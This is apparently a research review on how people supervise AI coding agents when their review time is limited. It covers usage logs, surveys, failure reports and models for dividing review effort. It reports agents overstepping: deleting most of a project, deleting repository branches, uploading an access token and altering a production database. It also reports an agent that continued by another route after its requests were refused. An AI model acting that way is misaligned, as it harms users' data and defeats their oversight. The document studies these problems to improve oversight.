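| Sessions run entirely on auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns (one in 1,000 is longer) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust, but the most experienced users may also differ from everyone else. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use agents that heavily may have less time for each session, which would fit the scarcity explanation, or they may have been keen on automation from the start. Anthropic could separate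 these explanations by comparing the same person's settings on days with one session and days with five.

The rise in interruptions makes it less likely that experienced users simply stop looking. Users on auto-approve have to interrupt to stop a bad action, because they no longer have the chance to refuse it beforehand. Anthropic therefore interprets the increases in auto-approval and interruptions as a change from approving each step to watching for trouble. This could still be a response to limited time, because one glance at a running session can replace 20 approvals, although the user gives up the check before each action.

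Interruptions are an imperfect sign of watchfulness, however. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they don't intervene much more often, and the increase is only four turns in every hundred. They leave 91 of every hundred turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether they were watching and satisfied during those turns or not watching at all.

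The growth in the longest turns is weaker evidence of a change in supervision. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. Users may also have been setting bigger tasks. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent between October 2025 and April 2026.

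The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If lack of time were the main cause of long turns, one would expect them to get longer when people went back to work. But mistakes usually matter more at work, so even busy people may have watched more closely.

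Turn length also misses some of the work that agents do unattended. If an orchestrator runs ten subagents at once, the turn may end sooner even though the user has just as much to check.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice of approaches in 35 percent of cases and asked for approval in 11 percent. Users might not need to watch an agent that asks at the right moments, but answering each question takes some of their limited time. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

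### Approval rates and Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the 93 percent approval rate it cites in its case for auto mode. Even a rate that high doesn't show that people aren't reading the requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, a careful reviewer who refuses it and six others that are merely unwanted approves 93, the same number as a reviewer who refuses seven at random and will usually let the harmful one through. The tests in which people refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands are much better evidence of inattention.

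Anthropic's records of its own staff show that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An agent that succeeds more often needs less correction, so Claude's improvement could explain the 39 percent drop even if staff were not short of time.

State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a viral claim about a June 2026 company report. The report found that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Staff may well have more to review, but that share doesn't show how long finished work waited for a person or how closely anybody read it. To measure waiting, the company would have to record when an agent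 finished or asked for help and when somebody responded.

### Separating fatigue and deadlines from trust

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The interviewees gave several reasons for checking less, which would all look the same in a usage log. The last column below is inferred from their accounts.

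| Reason | What an interviewee described | Would more review time change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | With three hours to deliver, letting the agent write the code and testing the result without reading it | Probably |
| Volume | Getting more permission requests than one person could go through | Probably |
| Habit | No longer caring after many similar requests | Perhaps not |
| Impatience | Having to click every ten seconds, which defeats the point of being faster | Probably not |
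| Trust | Paying less attention after the agent has worked reliably several times | No |

The clearest example of scarcity-driven delegation in these studies is the developer with the three-hour deadline, who blames the deadline for the missing review. Most cases are less clear. The rows on volume and habit both come from one interviewee, who is also one of two sources for the row on trust. Even that person might not know which reason mattered most.

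The survey doesn't settle the question either. Of the respondents, 42 percent sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload, but the survey combined all three reasons in one answer. Fifty-seven percent were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 32 percent watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Limiting the damage mattered to even more respondents, with 82 percent more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment and 81 percent when its access had clear limits. Respondents could choose several answers, so these figures don't show which reason mattered most.

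Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than preference. A tool that learns from past decisions could therefore make permanent the extra autonomy a user allowed during one busy week.

More time would not always make supervision possible. One interviewee complained that there was no real way to see what subagents were doing or what instructions they were following. A user who cannot see these things has to trust the orchestrator.

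Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They kept 203 of 583 submissions and rejected 251 because the respondents finished implausibly fast. Of those 203 developers, 64 percent often gave approval without close review for at least one of seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or using the internet.

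Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

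Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in their autonomy ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2 percent. One would expect this pattern if busy developers granted more autonomy than others, but temperament, trust and company rules could also produce it, and the survey didn't measure workload.

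It found that 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Trust does not easily explain these findings, because people with more reason to worry should trust agents less. Habit, fatigue or lack of time may be a better explanation. Some developers may also have had good protections in place and seen no need to read each request.

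The survey's most direct evidence on limited attention is that developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.24). Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved such code because rewriting it would take too long. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave this for future research to test.

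Developers also described what would make them willing to grant more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66 percent named more reliable agents, and 59 percent named agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo. But a developer who turns on auto-approve to clear a queue may do so before either condition is met.

### Shortcuts and smaller tasks

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 also wanted to save time, but some responded by giving agents less freedom. They split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, which made the results easier to review. One developer felt that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast" and wrote detailed specifications for the agent. These limited the agent's choice of methods in advance, so it needed less supervision later.

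Other shortcuts did reduce how much developers checked. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, while others skimmed its summaries for anything odd. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter, which is sensible when the stakes are low, even for someone with enough time to check.

Limited expertise had a similar effect. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit." The developer didn't know Go well enough to judge the code, so more time would have helped only if they had spent it learning the language.

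These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, which seems to contradict Anthropic's account of users who watch for trouble. But their tasks were short, so there was little to watch, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company. In the 2026 surveys, 57 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, though 40 percent also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Watching may have become more common as agents took on longer tasks, but people may also overstate how much they watch.

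In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh hold organisations responsible for much of the shortage. They argue that employers often put a person in charge of an agent without giving them the time, training or authority to supervise it, and that person then takes the blame when the agent fails. Passi also co-wrote the study of the 17 developers, so the two works are not fully independent.

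In one test, five agents worked out which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At about 225 words a minute, the reading speed given in the opening section, a person reviewing the exchange would need 32 minutes to read it all.

Their own fieldwork was in a biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, its answer fell within the accepted range, so a reviewer who had time to check only the final number would have missed the mistake. The researchers discovered it only when they went through the steps.

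The laboratory's job was to evaluate agents, so its staff had a reason to be thorough that an ordinary user may not have. The case shows what adequate review can require, but not whether people give agents more autonomy when they can't review them adequately.

### Failures that people report

The largest collection of failures is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for permission.) The researchers gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 were confirmed incidents, 49 were demonstrations of an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

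Auto-approval was a cause in 80 reports, or 28 percent. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, and a report could have several causes. Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn on auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Limited attention may therefore have contributed to many of these cases, but the researchers did not classify how busy each user was.

The count also doesn't show that auto-approval makes accidents more likely. Showing that would require comparing how common auto-approval is among failures and in ordinary use, which can't be done from failure reports alone. In Anthropic's logs, users ran between 20 and just over 40 percent of sessions entirely on auto-approve, depending on their experience, and the 28 percent in the failure reports falls within that range. The comparison is very rough because the reports cover 13 tools and a longer period,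 and auto-approved sessions may contain more actions or riskier ones.

Selection could distort the figure in either direction. A user who lost a whole drive is more likely to post about it than one who lost an afternoon's edits. A user who had turned off the safeguards may be too embarrassed to report the loss, or may leave that detail out. About 70 percent of the reports came from GitHub's issue pages, where developers describe faults in a tool, so the collection probably favours technical users and faults that someone could fix.

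Damage that nobody notices is the hardest to count. Among reports that showed whether the user knew about the harm, 83 percent involved users who noticed it immediately. The cases in which the victim never noticed came from security researchers. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. If an unattended agent quietly damages files, the incident is therefore unlikely to appear in a collection of failure reports unless somebody checks the files later.

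In 28 reports, the agent lost an instruction when the software summarised a long session. These failures came from the agent's limited memory, not the user's limited attention.

Interviews turn up milder failures that people might not post about. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route was consistent with the earlier refusals.

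Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model. In its short descriptions, it doesn't mention whether anyone had approved the actions or whether the engineers were busy, so the incidents are evidence that agents overstep, but not that limited oversight allowed them to.

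One case in Zhong and colleagues' collection comes closer, because the user deliberately removed a safeguard. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Lack of time may have played a part if the user would otherwise have checked each deletion. But the protection also blocked a legitimate task, so even a user with plenty of time might have turned it off. Zhong and colleagues cite the case as an example of a rule so restrictive that people disable it. To show that limited oversight capacity was the cause, one would need to know how many files the agent had to delete, whether the user could approve deletions one at a time, and why the protection was still off when the agent moved on to the rest of the project.

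## Models for dividing a limited review budget

Usage logs and interviews record what people do when they can't review everything. Researchers have also modelled how many of an agent's actions should go to a person, which waiting question that person should answer first, and where in a team of agents the checks should go. The advice differs between models, partly because their assumptions about the reviewer differ.

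### How many actions to escalate

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a guard, a program that sits between a coding agent and the computer. The guard gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard escalates it to a person for approval. Raising the threshold lets the agent take more actions without approval, so the person gets fewer requests.

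Choosing a threshold requires a judgment about how bad each mistake is. The paper uses these costs:

| Correct treatment of the action | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | 0 | 1 |
| Ask for approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block it | 50 | 1 |

Suppose an action is either safe or one the guard should block. Escalating carries a penalty of 1 either way, and allowing a bad action carries a penalty of 50, so escalating has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of a bad action exceeds 2 percent. The guard could rarely be 98 percent sure that a difficult action in the test was safe, and the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. The author chose the figure of 50, and a lower one would favour more autonomy.

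So far the calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, however many requests arrive. The paper then replaces this with a reviewer who tires. Let ℓ be the number of requests reviewed so far and C the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. The chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to 60 percent at the 45th request and 20 percent at the 65th, after which it stays at 20 percent.

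Of the 125 actions in the test set, 83 were dangerous, meaning the guard should have asked for approval or blocked them. With C at 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions went ahead when the guard escalated everything, and 42 percent of them went ahead when it escalated 64 percent of all actions. Escalating less stopped about 12 more dangerous actions.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard escalates everything |
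|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When capacity falls from 50 to 25, the best share to escalate also falls, so in this model a shortage of attention is a good reason to let the agent do more without asking. But the best share doesn't fall any further when capacity drops to 10. It is 64 percent of 125 requests, or 80, which is far more than the reviewer can handle while fresh. Escalating that many is still worthwhile because a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer.

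Extra requests do harm in this model because they arrive mixed in with the dangerous ones, so the reviewer is more tired when a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, adding low-risk ones at the end of the queue would do no harm. In the model, actions also can't wait for review. If they could, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handled 25 requests a day and recovered overnight would catch every dangerous action within five days. An overseer who can sort the queue or pause the agents should try that before letting more actions through.

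The fatigue in these results is an assumption, and no human reviewers took part. The author chose the shape of the fatigue curve, labelled the 125 actions alone and deliberately picked many hard ones. When a language model labelled them in the role of three different reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The percentages also count an action that only needed approval the same as one the guard should have blocked, so the cost table has no effect on them. The model shows that escalating more actions can be less safe if reviewers tire in this way, but it can't show what share a real team should escalate.

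The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system decides whether a person or an AI classifier should label each image, based on how many images the person has already labelled. It uses a curve in which the person's accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls as they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 percent and then falls towards 50 percent. If reviewers follow this curve, the riskiest request should come after a few easy ones.

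Zhang and colleagues' system was more accurate than earlier methods that treat human performance as constant, but they simulated the people as well. They took the general shape of the curve from psychology research and assumed that people don't recover at all during a session but recover fully before the next.

### Putting a price on questions

An agent may need information instead of permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. The agent can ask the manager or check the records of earlier orders, which may contain the date. In the meantime, it can compare suppliers' prices, which doesn't depend on the date.

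In their model, several such agents share one person. In each period, an agent can either search the records or do other work. It can continue while a question it has submitted is waiting, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

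Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that they do, and that each search finds the answer half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second has 21 percent if the first fails, and the fifth has 4 percent if the first four fail. An agent with no other work should search until another attempt is no longer worth the effort, and then ask.

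When agents share a person, answering one of them delays the others. Wang and colleagues measure this for each pair of tasks:

price of sharing = cost when both share one person − cost when each has its own

The price is easiest to calculate when both agents have finished their other work and only the person can supply the answers. In that case, it equals the smaller delay cost divided by the chance that the person is available. Suppose delays cost 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the task with the higher delay cost first. The other task then waits two periods longer on average, so the price is 2. If the person is available only a quarter of the time, the price doubles to 4. The deliberation cost in hierarchical reinforcement learning also discourages requests for attention, but it doesn't depend on who else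 is waiting.

In each period, a central controller uses these prices to decide which question to submit, which one the person should answer and which agents should search. It picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. It estimates future cost by adding up what each task would cost alone and the price for every pair. This avoids solving the whole problem at once, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

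Wang and colleagues compared this policy with the best possible one in 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Questions priced | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, never search | 30.9% | 236% |

For small teams, most of the benefit comes from weighing a search against asking the person, and the prices add little on average. They matter more in larger teams, and with 48 tasks they reduced costs by 12 percent compared with the same method without them. The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. Wrong estimates raised the average gap to at most 0.74 percent, but the worst-case gap reached 10 percent.

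The best order for answering questions depends on which other tasks are waiting as well as on how urgent each question is. In one example, task A is urgent and a search would probably find its answer, while task B is less urgent and a search would probably fail. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person has, it becomes better to answer B first and leave A to a search, which will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

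The model also shows why frequent questions aren't necessarily a poor use of attention. An agent with other work loses little by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. In one example, adding one unit of other work changes the best first step from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Letting agents withdraw questions also encourages them to ask early. In the same example, this option raises the chance that the person has to answer by the same amount, but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A company that rewarded agents for asking less could therefore end up with slower work and higher costs.

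Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on language-model agents that had to choose suppliers, with a script playing the person. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the agents asked all four of their questions and never searched. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, they searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions on average. The tasks and the model were the same, so scarce attention caused the agents to rely more on themselves, as the causal claim predicts. However, the researchers had programmed the controller to respond to scarcity. In that setting, pricing reduced costs by an average of 11 percent compared with the same method without prices, but results varied widely among the ten runs.

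These agents never acted on a guess, as real agents can, so the shortage made them search more or wait longer but not take more risks. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that can change when staff are short. If managers use that setting to let agents handle cases that staff would otherwise have taken, the product has a built-in way to delegate more when staff are scarce.

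### Placing checks in a chain of agents

A mistake by one agent can spoil the work of the agents that build on it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, sets out a theory of how much to delegate in such a workflow and where to check it. For each type of task, the theory needs the share of work the agent gets right before any correction (s), the share of errors a reviewer catches (c), the share of outputs the reviewer checks (k) and the quality the user requires (q). The quality that users receive is

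s + (1 − s) × c × k

To reach the required quality, the reviewer must check at least this share:

k = (q − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

Suppose the agent gets 55 percent of its work right, the reviewer catches 65 percent of errors and the user requires 80 percent quality. The reviewer then has to check about 85 percent of the work. Even checking everything would raise quality to only 84 percent. If the user needs 90 percent, no way of dividing the reviewer's time will reach it, and Azevedo advises against delegating the task until there is a better agent or reviewer, or a different division of the work.

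The theory also has a rule for dividing autonomy among types of task. The amount delegated under supervision should be proportional to

s × √(s(1 − s))

up to a limit that depends on how much the user trusts the agent. The expression is largest when the agent is right 75 percent of the time. Azevedo's reasoning is that reviewers find few errors in very good work, while very poor work needs redoing anyway. That makes sense as a way to divide review time. As a rule for autonomy it is odd, because a task the agent gets right 99 percent of the time would receive less than a third of the weight of one it gets right 75 percent of the time. This happens because the theory treats delegation as more burdensome when the agent is almost always right, and most users would probably assume the opposite.

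The most useful part of the theory for an overseer is masking, where a good reviewer hides a weak agent. Suppose two agents work in sequence. Each gets 80 percent of its work right if its input is correct, and a reviewer at the end catches 70 percent of all errors. Leaving out Azevedo's allowance for evidence that goes out of date, 64 percent of the work is right before review and 89 percent after it. If the first agent's error rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent, someone who watches only finished work sees the share that is right fall by only five points, to 84 percent.

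An overseer who bases an agent's autonomy on its corrected work will therefore grant too much. In Azevedo's simulation, the excess was 36 percent. The overseer can avoid this by recording how often each agent is right before and after correction, and basing the agent's autonomy on its accuracy before correction. This requires keeping a sample of each subagent's original output.

Azevedo recommends putting checks early in a chain, because every later agent then starts from better input, but the formulas don't always support this. If the reviewer in the example checked only the first agent, the final work would be 75 percent right, compared with 89 percent for a check at the end, which can catch errors from both agents. That comparison assumes inherited errors are as easy to spot as new ones, which may not be true once several agents have built on them. The case for an early check is stronger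 when one agent supplies many others. If the first agent supplies three agents and the reviewer has time for only one check, checking the first agent gives better average results than checking one of the three.

Azevedo's more general rule is to put the next check where it would most improve the final result, which may not be where errors are most common. When several agents depend on the same source, average quality can look steady even though they all fail together. In one simulation, the quality of the combined result dropped by 29 percent when the shared source failed.

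Scarce review time leads to less autonomy in this theory. The time a system can safely run without intervention is

(quality ceiling − required quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline

For a reconstructed software workflow, Azevedo estimated a ceiling of 0.86, a required quality of 0.75, a loss from complexity of 0.046 and a rate of decline of 0.012 per unit of time, which gives a safe period of about 5.3 units. If the team had less time for review and the ceiling fell to 0.83, the safe period would shrink to 2.8 units. A busy overseer who wants to keep the same standard should therefore let the agents run for less time, although people who are short of time are tempted to let them run longer.

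The theory has had little testing on real work. Azevedo tested it mainly in a simulator built on the same assumptions, so agreement between the theory and the simulator shows that the mathematics is consistent, but not that agents or reviewers behave as assumed. Even in the simulator, the formula overestimated safe running times by about 20 percent. The test on a reconstructed workflow of 2,400 items was not a study of a working team, and the main experiments did not compare the theory with strong alternative methods.

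### Where another review helps most

Spot checks can also show how reliable each agent is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a company that uses AI to predict people's answers to many survey questions and pays for some real answers to correct the predictions. The company must decide how many real answers to buy for each question.

Let A be the variation in people's answers that the AI can't account for, w the importance of the question and p the price of one answer. The best number of answers is proportional to

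√(wA / p)

A question with four times as much unexplained variation as another should get twice as many answers, because each extra answer reduces error less than the one before. If the two questions are equally important and their answers have the same price, this division needs only 10 percent fewer answers than an equal split to reach the same total error. Careful allocation therefore saves much only when questions differ considerably in difficulty.

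Because A is unknown at the start, Ye and colleagues collect three answers for every question, then assign each further answer to the question with the highest expected benefit, adding a bonus for questions they still know little about. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers. On a real survey of 68 questions with over 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5 percent, and the equal split was more accurate when the total was below about 1,650 answers.

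The equal split did better at first because early answers can be misleading. If the first few people happen to agree on a yes-or-no question, the question looks easy and the method collects too few additional answers. An overseer who checks a subagent's first few results, finds them all correct and moves on could make the same mistake. Checking all agents equally may be safer when the budget allows about 24 checks or fewer per agent, but that figure comes from survey questions, and the right number for agents could be very different.

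Ye and colleagues aim for accurate averages, but many overseers want to stop particular bad decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a review is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose chance of disease is above one in six (about 17 percent), and an AI model puts one patient's chance at 40 percent. If a radiologist's opinion could move that figure only to 25 or 70 percent, the hospital will treat the patient either way, so the review would not be valuable even if the radiologist knows much more than the model.

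They define boundary regret as the expected gain from being able to change the decision. To test it, they used five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When judging one radiologist's reading, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. They then ranked the images in several ways and calculated the benefit of having a radiologist review the top tenth. A correct decision earned one point, or five if it avoided the more serious mistake.

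| How the images were ranked | Both mistakes equally bad | Missed disease five times worse | False alarm five times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary regret | 8.8 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 7.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Model's uncertainty | 7.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| How much the radiologist's reading adds to the prediction | 4.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained classifier that chooses when to ask | 2.9 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
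| Random | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

The figures are points gained per 100 images. When both mistakes were equally bad, ranking by boundary regret gave more than twice the benefit of random review. Ranking by closeness to the threshold achieved most of that gain without any model of the radiologist, so it suits an overseer who knows little about the reviewer. When false alarms were much worse, few readings could change the decision, so no ranking helped much. Overseers should therefore decide how bad each kind of mistake is before choosing which of an agent's actions to review.

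*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also considers what a reviewer can do about an error. It recommends ranking an AI's answers by how likely each is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could still intervene, how much harm the error would do and how long the review would take. When there was time to review 20 percent of the answers, this ranking did almost exactly as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of the remaining errors, and better on another. The advantage on the second measure depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

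### What the models assume about reviewers

| Model | How reliable the reviewer is | What changes as reviews accumulate | Reviewers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | Perfect while fresh | Reliability falls to 20% | Simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Good but imperfect at the start | Reliability rises, then falls | Simulated |
| Wang and colleagues | Always right | Questions wait longer | Simulated or scripted |
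| Azevedo | Catches a fixed share of errors | Nothing | Simulated |
| Ye and colleagues | Answers vary from person to person | Nothing | Simulated, and real survey respondents |
| Shah and colleagues | Makes mistakes | Nothing | Five radiologists' recorded readings |

The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes fits the evidence least well. Early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. If a reviewer is that unreliable from the start, most dangerous actions will go ahead no matter what share the guard escalates, and improving the check matters more than finding the best threshold. Wang and colleagues have better reason to assume correct answers, because a manager usually knows the latest acceptable delivery date. Their limit of one answer per period is less realistic, because people often answer several questions in one sitting.

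The assumption that reviewers get worse under pressure has better support. The testers refused even less often after many requests, and there is also evidence from real work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. The research found that promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Greater experience might explain why they search less, but it should not make their patents worse. This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of time makes reviewers more lenient, though it concerns hours per application and is of little use for judging the effect of the number of requests in a day. Nobody has yet measured the full fatigue curve for people who review agents.

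If reviewers do get worse under pressure, Azevedo's theory overestimates the quality that review can achieve. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 65 percent of errors had to check about 85 percent of the work to reach the required 80 percent quality. If that much checking lowered the catch rate to 50 percent, even reviewing everything would give only 78 percent quality. A team that plans its review load using a catch rate measured on a quiet day could therefore miss its target.

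The models with fatigue also leave out slower changes, because they cover a single session or assume that reviewers start each session fully rested. Yu and colleagues studied code reviewers over periods of up to seven months. The reviewers' approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and comments fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become smaller, but improvements in their code could still explain the rise in approval.

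The typical wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' changes. Rotation could help if habit is the cause, but if the backlog is the cause, the other reviewers would be just as short of time, and the team would need more reviewers or fewer changes to review.

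## Deciding how much to delegate

Most models for dividing review time treat the agents' tasks and permissions as fixed, but an overseer can also choose which tasks to hand over, what the agent may access and when it has to stop. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose criteria for these choices. Their framework is an untested proposal, and it applies whether the delegator is a person or an orchestrator.

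### Which tasks to hand over

Reversibility is how fully anyone can undo a task's effects. A user can delete an email that an agent has drafted but can't recall one it has sent. Verifiability is how easy and cheap it is to check the result. Software can check a formal proof, while open-ended research needs either an expensive expert reader or an agent with a strong record. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. These properties vary independently. Sending an appointment reminder is irreversible but trivial, while a change to the tax rate in a shop's checkout is easy to undo and could still be expensive if nobody notices an error for a week.

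Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegator should hand off a task only if its result can be checked precisely. Otherwise, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a unit test. An orchestrator could split "improve the checkout page" into a loading-time target and a set of payment tests, but it would still have no test for whether customers find the page clear. Splitting also produces more results to check, so it saves an overseer time only where the checks are automatic.

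Whether a task is reversible determines what should happen if an agent fails at it. The orchestrator can give a reversible task to another agent, but work on an irreversible, critical task should stop at once or go to a person. Short, predictable tasks with little at stake can skip the whole procedure, because it would take more effort than the task is worth.

Having people review only irreversible actions could save a great deal of their attention. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of almost a million agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, a person would review eight of every 1,000 actions, which would take 16 minutes at two minutes each. Approving all 1,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. But the 0.8 percent figure relies on Claude's estimates from single actions, and almost half of the actions came from software engineering,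 where changes are unusually easy to undo. The agent or its software also has to identify an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that somebody will detect its failures, and that people can recover from them and stay in control. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can use more tools was stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify or reverse what they do. A company that connects its agent to the payroll system therefore has a reason to supervise the agent more closely, however well it performs.

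### Permissions and responsibility down the chain

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, a delegating agent passes on only the permissions the subtask needs. For example, a subagent that looks up late orders might get read-only access to the rows for one month. This is stricter than the usual default in Claude Code, where subagents inherit the main conversation's permissions. Routine work can run on standing permissions, but access to something like medical records should last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent below it.

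Reid and colleagues also propose checking authority again at each privileged action, because models tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. For subagents that outlive their parent, they recommend a shutdown signal that passes down the chain and a time limit on every subagent. A busy overseer can set these controls once and then leave agents alone for longer.

Responsibility is harder to pass down. Suppose a user instructs agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates part of the work to C. Tomašev and colleagues would make B answerable to A for C's mistakes. B would check C's work and sign a report on it, and A would check both B's own work and B's checking. The user wouldn't have to inspect C, but a careless check by B could mislead both A and the user.

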